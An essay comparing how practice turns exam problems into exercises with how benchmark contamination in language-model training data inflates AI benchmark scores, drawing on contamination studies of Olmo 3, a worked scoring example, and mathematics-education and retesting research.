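# How published test problems become exercises, and what this does to AI benchmarks

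## Problems, exercises and benchmarks

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare models. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of mathematics or programming questions, because answering them seems to take reasoning. Many benchmarks are also public. Companies train language models on text from the public web, so a model's training text may include a benchmark's questions, or similar ones, before anyone tests the model on them.

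Mathematics teachers have a similar difficulty with examinations. A question tests problem solving only while the student has no method for it. Once the student has practised that question, or enough others of its type, it becomes an exercise. A right answer then shows that the practice worked, but no longer shows that the student could have found the method alone.

### What makes a task a problem

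The word "problem" has two conflicting senses in mathematics. Schoenfeld (1992), in *Learning to think mathematically*, took both from a Webster's dictionary. A problem is either any piece of mathematics that somebody has to do, or a question that is "perplexing or difficult". School textbooks mostly use the first sense, while research on mathematics education uses a version of the second. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics' *Principles and Standards for School Mathematics* (2000), an American curriculum document, describes problem solving as engaging in "a task for which the solution method is not known in ...". Foster (2023), in *Problem solving in the mathematics curriculum*, pairs this description with a statement from Schoenfeld's 1985 book *Mathematical Problem Solving* that for anyone with ready access to a solution schema (a remembered plan for tasks of that sort), "that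 task is an exercise and not a problem". Jäder, in *Nordic Studies in Mathematics Education*, makes the same distinction between having access to a method and having to construct one.

A task is a problem if the solver does not know a method of solution in advance, and an exercise if the solver does, however long or difficult the work. Schoenfeld (2013), in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice*, gives the example of solving 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns without a computer. He might struggle with the computations for a very long time, but he knows how to do them, so the task is not a problem for him in this sense. Putting the arithmetic in a story does not change this. Foster's example asks how many sweets two children have in total if one has 15 and the other has 20. For many pupils this is just 15 + 20, because they know from the word "total" that they should add.

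Foster also has an example in which a single task changes category twice. The task is 11,111 × 11,111. Someone who has learned long multiplication can write out five rows, each of them 11,111 shifted one place further to the left, and add up the columns. That is tedious, but the person knows every step before starting, so it is an exercise. Now suppose the same person notices the repeated digits and wants a shorter route. They have no method for that, and the task has become a problem. The way through is to see that every digit in the rows is a 1, so each column adds up to the number of rows that overlap there: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Nothing carries, and the answer is 123,454,321. Somebody who has multiplied such numbers before may know this pattern and write the answer down at once, which makes the task an exercise again, this time for a reason that has nothing to do with long multiplication.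 (The pattern has a limit. With ten ones in each number the middle column adds up to ten, a digit carries, and anyone who remembers the pattern without the reason for it will get the answer wrong.)

Textbooks deliberately turn problems into exercises. Schoenfeld's 1992 chapter reproduces part of a page from W. J. Milne's *A Mental Arithmetic* (1897), in which Milne works out the cost of ploughing 32 acres at $3.75 an acre. Since $3.75 is three-eighths of $10, the cost is three-eighths of $320, or $120. The next question is the price of 72 sheep at $6.25 a head, and the same method gives five-eighths of $720, or $450. The method keeps working down the page, and Milne adds a hint at question 61, which needs $100 in place of $10. The one worked solution turns all these questions into exercises, even before the pupil has read them.

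Therefore, nobody can tell problems from exercises just by reading the questions. A teacher can make a fair guess because the pupils in a class have mostly had the same lessons, although Foster points out that the answer still depends on what each pupil has retained. An AI model's equivalent of those lessons is its training data, which few developers publish.

### How test questions get into training text

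In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school mathematics word problems, the metric is an exact match with the correct answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Each question is called an item. The metric measures only whether the final answer is right, so the claim that a high-scoring model can reason is an inference.

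A score's validity is how well it supports such an inference. Bean and colleagues use the psychologists' term, construct validity, and only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark had it. For GSM8K, validity depends largely on how broad the inference is. A good score is decent evidence that a model can do grade-school mathematics questions, but Bean and colleagues ask for more clarity when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning in general.

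A language model is a program that predicts how a stretch of text continues. Its developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The procedure is the same for benchmark items as for any other text, so if the text contains a benchmark question followed by its answer, the adjustments make that answer more probable after that question.

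Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few models whose training data anyone can inspect. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers first trained it on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, then on 100 billion tokens that included a substantial amount of mathematics and programming tasks. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses the first collection to train other models, reports that it is about 76% web crawl, 14% scientific PDFs and 7% code by weight, with most of the rest mathematical text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists a collection of mathematics web pages and code from GitHub among the sources for the previous model in the series.

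Authors publish a benchmark so that others can run it, and people then copy the items into code repositories, quote them in papers and discuss them online. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) allows that developers may include test items in training data deliberately or collect them indiscriminately with other web content. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers try to avoid it. Some items were public before the benchmark existed, since 38.2% of the benchmarks in their review reuse earlier benchmarks or human examinations.

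Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents of them, in a model's training data. An exact duplicate repeats an item word for word, or nearly so, while a semantic duplicate poses an equivalent question in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. The test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which means taking a list that contains other lists and returning all the elements in a single list. Olmo 3's training text contains a function that does this, with a different description and technique. The two texts share almost no phrases, but a model that has learned one has what it needs to solve the other. The paper's definition of a semantic duplicate also includes training examples that pose a more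 general task containing the test item.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of the data from the later stages of its training. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this error. The search also found semantic duplicates of every MBPP item and of 76% of the items from CodeForces, a programming contest site. A second language model made most of the judgements about which items were semantic duplicates. When the researchers checked it against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, it missed real duplicates more often than it wrongly labelled pairs as duplicates, so the figures are probably too low.

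Developers filter their training data, usually by looking for strings it shares with test items, such as any run of thirteen words that occurs in both. This method misses paraphrases. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the semantic duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), fragments of solutions, records of discussions, and synthetic data (training text written by another model) can also survive the removal of exact copies.

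### Three ways a score can rise

A model's score on a benchmark can rise for three reasons. The model may remember an item's answer or full solution, which is answer recall. It may recognise the type of item and apply a rehearsed method, as Milne's pupils did with the sheep, which is method recall. Or it may have got better at finding methods it did not already have. Only the third is a real gain in problem solving, and we cannot tell from the score alone which of them raised it.

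Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, illustrate the difference with a thought experiment in which one model has seen three questions of the GSM8K kind and another has seen 10,000. The first model may still need to reason to answer a fourth question, by which they mean search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the question. The second may only need to complete a familiar pattern to answer its 10,001st, which they compare to "muscle memory". They call this state comprehension and reserve "memorisation" for near-exact reproduction of text. Their memorisation corresponds to answer recall and their comprehension, in this example, to method recall.

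This can happen even if none of the 10,000 questions is in the test. Nwadike and colleagues use "task contamination" for cases where a benchmark's practice examples have entered the training data, and "test data contamination" for cases where the test items themselves or near-duplicates have. Even if a developer deleted every copy of every test item from the training data, the whole benchmark could still be exercises for the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that test AI models. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers this case by warning that training on a benchmark's contents "or formats" can raise scores.

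The thought experiment cannot show how many questions it takes for a problem to become an exercise. A person who has done three multiplications by the standard method may already be doing an exercise on the fourth, while a model might still be reasoning on the 10,001st question if the questions vary enough.

In principle, answer recall, method recall and better reasoning can be told apart by where the gains appear. Answer recall should help only with items the model has trained on. Method recall should also help with the benchmark's other items, and better reasoning should help on different tests as well. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark, with worked solutions by a stronger model, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. With exact copies of MBPP items, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 63.0% on the half it had trained on but only to 48.8%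 on the other half, which looks like answer recall. With MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning questions about stories, accuracy rose from 66.0% to about 87% on both halves and stayed flat on a set of detective puzzles. That looks like method recall, although the model was already close to guessing on the detective puzzles before this training, so a wider improvement would have been hard to detect there.

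In a third result, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on both halves of MBPP and also increased accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model may have become a better programmer, or it may have only learned a method for writing short Python functions, which both benchmarks require.

Whether method recall matters depends on what the score is used for. Spiesberger and colleagues themselves raise the objection that developers may just want to bring every common task within the range of what a model has practised, and that a model that does its users' tasks by rehearsed methods still does them. Most of what a competent engineer does in a week is exercises. The objection is a good one if the score is used to conclude that the model can handle questions of this type, but not if it is used to conclude that the model will cope with a type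 it has not practised.

### A weaker model with a higher score

A small calculation shows what answer recall alone can do to a ranking. Suppose that model A can reason out 40% of a benchmark's items. Its training data contained 30% of the items, and it recalls the answer to a seen item nine times in ten. On the unseen 70% it scores 40%. On a seen item it recalls the answer with probability 0.9, and in the remaining tenth of cases it can still reason, which adds 0.1 × 0.40. That makes 0.94. Its score is

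0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.562, or 56.2%.

Model B can reason out 50% of the items and has seen none of them. It scores 50% and ranks below A.

For a model that can reason out a share r of the items, has seen a share s and recalls seen items at a rate m, the same steps give a score of r + s × m × (1 − r). The factor (1 − r) appears because recall helps only on items the model would otherwise get wrong, so a weak model gains more than a strong one from the same exposure. A gains 16.2 points, while a model that could reason out 90% of the items would gain only 2.7. A matches B's score once it has seen about 18.5% of the items. If B had seen the same 30% as A, and recalled them as well, it would score 63.5% and still rank above A, but the measured gap would be 7.3 points instead of the real 10.

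The seen items are probably easier than the rest, though the calculation assumes they are equally hard. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates more often for the easier CodeForces items, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that easy items are more likely to occur word for word in training data, since specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. If so, having seen the items raises A's score by less, because A would have solved more of them anyway. If A could solve 60% of the seen items by reasoning, and still 40% of the whole benchmark, it would score 50.8% and narrowly beat B. If it could solve 63% of the seen items that way, the two would tie.

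The calculation also assumes that a failed recall leaves A's reasoning unaffected. A model could instead partly recall an item and give a wrong answer it would otherwise have avoided. This assumption matters much less, because A would score 55.0% even if every failed recall ended in a wrong answer.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model trained on copies of benchmarks scored lower on some of them than a model trained without the copies. Both were versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. One was trained further on 10,000 clean examples plus three full copies of each of six benchmarks, and the other on 1.2 million clean examples with no added test items. On Minerva Math, one of the six, the contaminated version scored 44.49% and the clean one 37.50%. On questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition,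 the extra clean training helped more than the copies did. The contaminated version scored 40% on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, while the clean version scored 62.5% and 60%.

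## What mathematics educators observe in examinations

Examination boards write new papers every year, and candidates prepare by working through the old ones. People who design and study these papers have long complained about how this preparation affects the questions, but they argue mostly from experience and have few measurements.

The Advisory Committee on Mathematics Education (ACME) was a British expert body that advised on education policy. In *Problem solving in mathematics* (2016), ACME tells examiners to avoid predictability. A question loses value as a test of problem solving when the task is very familiar to the student, when the question names the method, or when it is heavily scaffolded, with prompts that lead the student through the steps.

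*Assessment in the service of learning* (Burkhardt and Schoenfeld, 2018) recommends a simple task about a jacket that costs $32 before a sale. The shop cuts its prices by 25% in the first week and by another 25% each week after that. Alan thinks everything will be free after four weeks, and the student has to decide whether he is right. The student needs to notice that each cut applies to the already reduced price, so the jacket costs $24, then $18, then $13.50, and about $10.13 in the fourth week. An examiner could name the method by adding "multiply by 0.75 for each week", or scaffold the task by asking for the four prices in separate parts. Either change leaves the student with only arithmetic. A month of lessons on compound percentages has the same effect without changing the question's wording.

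ACME also claims, in a footnote, that the quality and extent of problem solving in British public examinations have "substantially diminished over the last 50 years", beginning with A levels (taken at 18) in the 1960s and continuing through the introduction of the GCSE (taken at 16) in 1988 and later revisions. The footnote has no data or citation, so this is expert judgement, from a committee that was arguing for more problem solving in examinations. Burkhardt and Schoenfeld report that the mathematics GCSE has consisted entirely of short questions that take a successful student about 90 seconds each, which leaves little time to look for a method. This is consistent with ACME's claim but does not compare the GCSE with earlier examinations. Even a comparison of old and new papers would not fully settle the matter, because a question from 1965 that looks demanding today may have been standard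 drill for the pupils who sat it.

### How a new question type becomes familiar

Another of Burkhardt and Schoenfeld's tasks, Skeleton Tower, shows the process step by step. The tower has a central column six cubes high and four arms that step down from it, each with columns of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 cubes. The student has to count the cubes and then find a rule for a tower of any height n. Most 16-year-olds start by counting, and then write something like 4(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) + 6, which is 66. A few see a neater way, which is to turn two opposite arms upside down and place them on top of the other two. The tower then becomes a flat rectangle n cubes high and 2n − 1 cubes wide, so the rule is n(2n − 1).

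Suppose that an examination board sets this task for the first time. Hardly any candidate already has a method for it, so the marks reflect how well they can find one. After the paper circulates, teachers go through the solution with next year's class. Because they expect the board to change the details, they also set towers with three or five arms. By the next summer, a candidate who sees any tower of this sort knows to add up one arm, multiply by the number of arms, and add the central column. For a tower with three arms and a height of six, the candidate can write down 3 × 15 + 6 = 51 cubes without having solved a problem. The question is worth as many marks as before, and the average score has gone up.

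Lithner (2012), in *Learning mathematics by creative or imitative reasoning*, describes the same change in a single pupil. Counting the possible outfits from 3 pairs of trousers and 4 shirts may be a problem for a grade 3 pupil, but it becomes routine after several similar questions or an explanation from the teacher.

Teachers have strong reasons to provide this practice when scores have consequences. According to Burkhardt and Schoenfeld, governments in the UK and the US use test results to change schools' budgets and teachers' career prospects, and most teachers then narrow classwork to the types of task in the tests. Burkhardt and two colleagues summed this up in 1990 as "What You Test Is What You Get". Surveys such as PISA, which compares pupils across countries, don't affect lessons in this way because they have no such consequences for schools. From informal surveys, Burkhardt and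 Schoenfeld estimate that American teachers spend around 20 days of mathematics time a year on test practice.

The effect can reach pupils who are years away from the examination. In the late 1980s the Australian state of Victoria introduced a school-leaving certificate for 18-year-olds with a wider range of mathematical tasks. Burkhardt and Schoenfeld cite a study by Barnes, Clarke and Stephens, which found that the new kinds of problem solving became part of the curriculum throughout secondary school. This was presumably good for the pupils, but it also meant that they had practised for the examination for years before sitting it.

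Ordinary textbooks have a similar effect. *Principles for designing mathematical tasks that enhance imitative and creative reasoning* (Lithner, 2017) cites a study by Jäder and colleagues of common textbooks from twelve countries. Students could solve 79% of the tasks by imitating a procedure given in the book, and another 13% by making small changes to one. Only 9% required them to construct a method. When textbooks adopt a new type of question, they will probably include a worked example above it.

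### Testing Strategic Skills

In the 1980s an English examination board introduced new question types and helped schools prepare for them. The board, then the largest in England, had published a list of seven kinds of "knowledge and abilities to be tested", but its papers covered only two, or perhaps three, of them. In a project called Testing Strategic Skills, the board worked with the Shell Centre, a mathematics education group at the University of Nottingham, to add one missing type of task each year. Each addition changed about 5% of the examination and came with teaching materials that an ordinary teacher could use to prepare a class. Burkhardt and Schoenfeld report that markers could score the new tasks reliably, that teachers and students liked the gradual pace, and that students became substantially better at the new types. They call the improvement "hardly surprising", since nobody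 had taught these tasks before, and give no figures for it.

It is hard to tell whether the students became better problem solvers or learned some new exercises. Hurdles Race, a task from the same period and the same group's publications, shows why. Students see a graph of distance against time for three runners and write a commentary on the race. Runner C takes the lead, but C's line goes flat after about 15 seconds, which means C has stopped, probably after tripping on a hurdle. A then leads for a while but fades, and B wins. B's line ends furthest to the left because B took the least time, but many students read the graph as a picture of the race and pick the runner whose line goes furthest to the right.

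A class that has spent some weeks on such graphs knows that a flat stretch means a stop and that a crossing means two runners are level. If the next examination has a swimming race, these students will do well, in large part because they recall the method. But anyone who knows these facts and can combine them into a sensible story understands distance–time graphs. This is real mathematical knowledge, useful outside the examination.

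The reported improvement is consistent with each of these possibilities. Teaching materials came with each new type of task, so candidates had normally prepared for it before it first appeared in an examination, and even the first year's scores measured taught performance. A better test would have been to give an unannounced type of task both to classes that had been through two or three years of the programme and to classes that had not. If the first group had done better, the programme would have taught them something about unfamiliar tasks in general. Burkhardt and Schoenfeld describe no such comparison, and their explanation, that the tasks were previously untaught, fits newly learned methods at least as well as it fits a general gain.

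Even so, the project was not a failure. The board had promised to test seven abilities but was testing only two or three, and adding the others to the examination got teachers to teach them.

### Recall and construction in Swedish tests

Some Swedish researchers have looked more closely at what students do when they answer familiar and unfamiliar questions. *What types of mathematical reasoning are evaluated in school mathematics?* summarises four papers from 2005 and 2006 by Boesen, two of them written with Palm and Lithner. They use Lithner's division of reasoning into imitative and creative. Imitative reasoning includes remembering a whole answer and remembering a procedure, which correspond to answer recall and method recall. According to Lithner, remembering a whole answer is enough for only a small proportion of school tasks, such as reproducing a proof or stating that a litre is 1,000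 cubic centimetres. Students who imitate are therefore mostly recalling methods. (A language model can store far more text than a student, so answer recall is a more serious possibility there.)

Creative reasoning, in this sense, means that a student constructs a line of reasoning that is new to them, or reconstructs one they have forgotten, and supports it with arguments based on the mathematics involved. It does not require exceptional talent. For example, one student might simplify x⁵ × x³ by remembering the rule and adding the exponents, while another writes out five x's and then three more and counts them. Both write x⁸, so a marker who sees only the final answer cannot tell which method each student used.

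The first of the papers classified the tasks in upper-secondary tests, both national examinations and tests teachers wrote for their own classes, by the reasoning a student would need. The summary illustrates imitation with two questions from one textbook. In a solved example, 16 of a school's 80 leavers have applied for a science programme, and the solution is 16/80 = 20%. In a later task, 84 of 400 cars outside a school are speeding, and the student only has to put the new numbers into the same division. In a task at the opposite end from imitation, the student has to suggest measurements for an aquarium of about 160 litres. The student will know how to multiply length, width and height, but has to work backwards from 160,000 cubic centimetres to three sensible lengths, such as 80, 50 and 40 cm, and there are many good answers.

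In the national tests, 64% of the tasks required some creative reasoning. In the teachers' own tests, the share was between 20% and 33%, depending on the study programme. Even when courses were counted separately, the lowest share in the national tests (51%) was above the highest share in the teachers' tests (42%).

The researchers also separated "local" from "global" creative reasoning. *Dependence between creative and non-creative mathematical reasoning in national physics tests* explains that a local task is mainly imitative, with one minor step that the student has to create. Local tasks made up 14% of the national tests and 9% to 16% of the teachers' tests. Nearly all of the difference came from global tasks like the aquarium, which made up 50% of the national tests but only 11% to 16% of the teachers'. So the teachers did include questions with a small twist, but they rarely included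 one for which the class had no method at all.

Such a classification is a prediction about students, and it could be wrong. In the second paper, Boesen, Lithner and Palm checked it by analysing students' solutions in a real national test. The reasoning students used closely matched the reasoning the tasks required. Students generally imitated when they could, and constructed a solution much more often when they could not.

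Half of this result is close to true by definition, because a student who has no method to recall must construct one, guess or give up. The more informative half is that students who had a method used it, even in an important examination where they were free to work the question out afresh. The researchers could also predict this fairly well from the tasks and from what the students had been taught. But the familiar and unfamiliar tasks may also have differed in other ways, such as difficulty or wording. To show that familiarity itself makes the difference, researchers would have to give the same task to students who had practised it and to students who had not.

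Boesen's two remaining papers suggest that teachers do not always teach to the test. If they did, the aquarium questions should have spread from the national tests into classroom tests. Boesen found that the national tests had only a modest influence on the tests teachers wrote, although some teachers copied them deliberately. In interviews, teachers showed little awareness of the difference between imitative and creative tasks. They also said that creative tasks take a long time to write, that not every student can learn to do them, and that they wanted as many students as possible to pass. The drilling step therefore depends on whether teachers notice what is new about a question, and probably also on how the results affect them and their school. Commercial AI developers, who compete on published benchmark scores, look more like the teachers in Burkhardt and Schoenfeld's account than the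 teachers Boesen studied.

### The case for rehearsal

Many mathematics educators would disagree that practice is a kind of cheating, and they have good arguments.

Foster thinks that schools teach too little about how to solve problems. General advice such as "draw a diagram" has a poor record, because a student who is stuck does not know which diagram to draw. He wants teachers to explicitly teach tactics that are each useful within a small area of mathematics. His main example is "draw an auxiliary line", meaning a line that is not in the original figure. In 1922 Edward Langley published a puzzle about a triangle with angles of 80°, 80° and 20°. The task is to show that a certain angle is 30°. It needs only elementary facts about angles, yet most people who know those facts make no progress. The puzzle becomes manageable once a line is added parallel to the base.

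Foster denies that such a tactic reduces the puzzle to an exercise, because a student who knows that an extra line will help must still decide where it goes and what to do with it. This seems right for a student who has just learned the tactic, but it is less clear for one who has done fifty auxiliary-line problems and has started to remember where the line usually goes. Practice moves students gradually from having no method to having a complete one, so a question type may lose its value for testing bit by bit over several years.

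Foster's lessons also include problems on which a tactic fails. To find the chance of a total of 10 with two dice, a student can draw a six-by-six table and count 3 of the 36 squares. With three dice the question looks almost the same, but the student would need six such tables. A tree diagram can at least show all 216 outcomes in one drawing. Students who compare these cases learn when to use a tactic as well as how. Foster admits there is no empirical evidence yet that such a programme produces better problem solvers. He points to Japan, where teachers use similar lessons and pupils did much better than English pupils in a 2019 international study. However, Japanese and English schools differ in many other ways.

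Burkhardt and Schoenfeld defend practice on different grounds. They argue that teachers will teach to the test regardless, so examiners should write tests worth teaching to. They object to the 20 days of test practice because the short questions in current tests are poor mathematics. Preparing for tasks with long chains of reasoning would be "valuable learning time", and they would like teachers to do more of it. They think better tests would be worth the money. Teaching mathematics to one American student costs about $2,000 a year, so 20 days of unproductive practice wastes around $200. The test itself costs $2, so a $20 test that made the practice worthwhile would be a bargain. They also welcome the release of tasks like Skeleton Tower after the examination, because classes can then discuss them.

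Lithner is more worried about imitation than any of these authors, but he agrees that rote learning has its uses, since a student who does not have to think about routine steps has more working memory left for the hard ones. He complains that rote learning dominates lessons.

These arguments are about what is good for students. Even if they are all correct, practice can still make an examination a worse measurement. A class that spends two lessons discussing Skeleton Tower has probably learned some worthwhile algebra. If the board sets another tower problem next year, the class will deserve its marks, but those marks will be weak evidence of how its students handle an unfamiliar task.

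ACME suggests that examiners can recover some of the information by changing an assumption in a question and seeing whether the student's reasoning changes with it. If the shop instead took 25% of the original price off the jacket every week, the price would fall by $8 each time, from $32 to $24, $16, $8 and $0, and Alan would be right. A student who has learned to multiply by 0.75 whenever a question mentions repeated discounts would still answer $10.13.

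## Experiments on practice and repeated tests with students

Students who practise a lot for a test differ in other ways from students who do not. They may have better teachers or like the subject more, and either would raise their scores even without practice. To measure the effect of practice, researchers have to assign it at random. Examination boards rarely allow this, but PISA, which tests 15-year-olds, does something similar for other reasons.

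### One more hour of mathematics

PISA has more questions than one student could answer, so its organisers spread them over 13 booklets and hand these out at random. In 2012 every booklet took two hours. Four contained half an hour of mathematics, three contained an hour, and six contained an hour and a half, with reading and science questions filling the rest. Many students then took a second, 40-minute test on a computer. Avvisati and Borgonovi (2020), in *Learning Mathematics Problem Solving through Test Practice*, treated this arrangement as a randomised trial of mathematics practice.

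The main sample was 19,355 students in 32 countries whose second test was entirely mathematics. Most took it on the afternoon of the same day as the first. By then, students with the least mathematics in their first-test booklet had worked through 12 mathematics questions, and students with the most had worked through 36 or 37. No question appeared in both tests, and nobody told the students which of their answers were right, so recalling answers could not have helped them. But the two tests did share types of question. For example, Drip Rate in the booklet and CD Production on the computer both need simple proportional reasoning. All the students had spent two hours on the first test, whatever its subjects, so the groups had equal practice at following instructions and managing their time.

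An extra hour of mathematics in the booklet raised the score on the second test by 2.29 points. PISA scores have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 100 points, so the gain was about 2% of a standard deviation. With that gain, a student in the middle of the ranking would overtake fewer than one in a hundred of the others. The standard error was 0.84, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. However, when Avvisati and Borgonovi adjusted for the students' background instead of their mathematics score in the booklet, the estimate became less precise (2.65, with a standard error of 1.48) and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

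More practice did not clearly raise scores further. Compared with students who had half an hour of mathematics, those with an hour scored 2.40 points higher and those with an hour and a half scored 2.41 points higher. Avvisati and Borgonovi could not rule out a steady gain per hour, and they suggest that five extra hours, spaced out, might raise scores by about 10% of a standard deviation, though their group averages give little support for that.

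The gain was mostly among boys, who improved by 4.12 points per hour, while girls improved by 0.34, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference only just passed the 5% threshold (p = 0.045) and was one of four such comparisons between groups of students in the paper, so it needs repeating. The estimates also tended to be higher for students who were already good at mathematics, perhaps because without feedback a weak student may just practise a wrong method, but the data are also compatible with no difference. In Brazil, Italy and the Slovak Republic, where the second test came between one and seven days later, the estimate was 7.87 points. Its margin of error is large, but there is no sign that the gain disappeared in that time.

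Another 19,481 students took a second test of general problem solving, which needed no mathematical knowledge. The extra mathematics made no detectable difference to their scores (0.95 points, standard error 1.16). Avvisati and Borgonovi conclude that the practice had improved mathematics in particular. This is plausible, but the 95% interval around 0.95 runs from about −1.3 to 3.2, which includes the 2.29 points from the main experiment. The trial shows that a little practice helps with new questions of the same types, but not that the benefit is limited to those types.

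An effect of two percent of a standard deviation is also a poor guide to what months of preparation can do. These students had already had years of mathematics lessons, they got at most an hour more practice than the others, and no teacher went through the answers.

### Taking the same test twice

Employers and colleges often let applicants retake cognitive ability tests, so psychologists have a lot of data on how scores change. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 50 studies with 134,436 participants. Scores rose by about 0.26 standard deviations on retesting, or about four points on an IQ scale. They rose more if people were coached between tests or if the second test was identical to the first.

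People can be retested with the identical test or with an alternate form, which has different items of the same kind and difficulty. Scharfen, Blum and Holling (2018), in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, list four meta-analyses of retesting, the earliest by Kulik, Kulik and Bangert in 1984. Their estimates of the gain from the first test to the second range from 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations. Much of this range comes from which form people take. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, put the average gain at 0.37 to 0.42 for the identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 for an alternate form.

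People who retake an identical test and people who take a version with different items have both sat such a test before. They know the instructions and the time limit, are probably less nervous, and have had a chance to work out how to approach the items. These advantages contribute to both groups' gains, so subtracting one gain from the other leaves only the advantage of seeing the same items again. That advantage is between 0.14 and 0.20 standard deviations, or two to three IQ points. Somewhat more than half of the gain from an identical test would therefore remain if all the items were changed.

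This subtraction is rough, because the averages come from studies with different tests and different intervals between sittings. It also measures more than answer recall. Scharfen, Blum and Holling point out that recognising an item can calm people and make it easier to apply a strategy, even if they have forgotten the answer.

Another finding suggests that remembering answers accounts for a fairly small part of the gain from retesting. Sommer and Arendasy report that when the items in an alternate form differ from the originals only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as with an identical test. For example, the next number in the series 3, 6, 12, 24 is 48. A surface change might turn the series into 5, 10, 20, 40, where the answer is 80. Remembering "48" no longer helps, but anyone who remembers the doubling rule can solve it. The series 2, 5, 11, 23 looks similar but requires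 doubling and adding one, so the old rule fails. If people gain nearly as much on 5, 10, 20, 40 as on an exact repeat of the original series, they must mostly have remembered the rule rather than the answer.

The gain on alternate forms needs another explanation. In *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*, Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) take three possible explanations from earlier work by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad. People may have become more able, they may have lost a handicap such as anxiety or unfamiliarity with the format, or they may have learned skills that work only on this kind of test. Scharfen and colleagues doubt that just taking a test can raise a complex ability. Sommer and Arendasy likewise cite many studies in which the gains did not extend to broader abilities, and they favour the explanation that people refine their strategies. On this account, people working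 on fairly easy items have attention to spare, so they notice which approach works on which sort of item and choose better next time.

In *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, Arendasy and Sommer (2017) gave 960 people four ability tests twice, about a month apart. They randomly assigned people to five conditions, which differed in the form of the retest and in whether a computer adapted the items to each person. An adaptive test mostly uses items that the person has about an even chance of getting right, so it includes few easy ones to learn from. The retest gain was substantially smaller when the first test was adaptive. This is hard to explain if people only remember items or get used to the testing room, and it suggests that they learn methods while taking the test.

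For people, the gains from this kind of learning seem to stop quickly. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies and found no further gains after the third test. *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026) tested 203 people three times and found that scores rose by about two-thirds of a standard deviation at each retest, which does not fit these averages. The gains were largest on memory tasks and smallest on creative ones.

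### A school district changes its test

Retest studies usually give people one or two practice runs, but schools can prepare pupils for a particular test all year, for many years in a row. If scores then rise by more than pupils' knowledge of the subject, the difference is called score inflation. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) looked for score inflation in a large, poor, urban school district in the United States.

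Until the spring of 1986, the district gave its third-grade pupils, who are eight or nine years old, a commercial multiple-choice test that the paper calls Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. The district published each school's median result, and people there considered the stakes high. Results were reported in grade equivalents, where 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade and was the national average for pupils tested in spring. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the last year of Test C, 3.7 in the first year of Test B, and 4.3 by 1990. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that the schools had declined and then fully recovered.

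In 1990 Koretz and colleagues gave the old Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools, which had stopped preparing for it four years earlier. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below the schools' 1986 result on that test, even though their scores had fully recovered on Test B.

If the pupils had improved at mathematics generally, and not just at Test B, their gains should also have appeared on Test C, which was also meant to measure third-grade mathematics but which they had not prepared for. Scores were lower on whichever test was unfamiliar, which suggests that Test C was not simply harder. In 1986, when Test C was the familiar test, the schools did better on it than they did on Test B a year later.

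Part of the fall in 1987 came from Test B's norms, the national results the publisher uses to convert scores into grade equivalents. They were seven years newer than Test C's norms and harder to match. In 1990, Test C's older norms inflated its results. When Koretz and colleagues converted these results to newer norms, the median school's score dropped to 3.7, six months below its score on Test B.

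The paper also compares how the same pupils did on Test B and on another test. There were three such comparisons, each with a separate group of pupils, and Koretz and colleagues report these results for mathematics:

| Other test | What was new to the pupils | Score compared with Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | The items | Same percentile, 1 month lower |
| Test C | The items and the overall design of the test | 16 percentile points and 7 months lower |
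| Specially written alternate test | The items and the question formats | 15 percentile points and 7 months lower |

The specially written test covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. Such questions are harder for any pupil, so the researchers first worked out how scores on the two tests correspond in two other districts where Test B was not the high-stakes test. The seven-month figure includes this adjustment.

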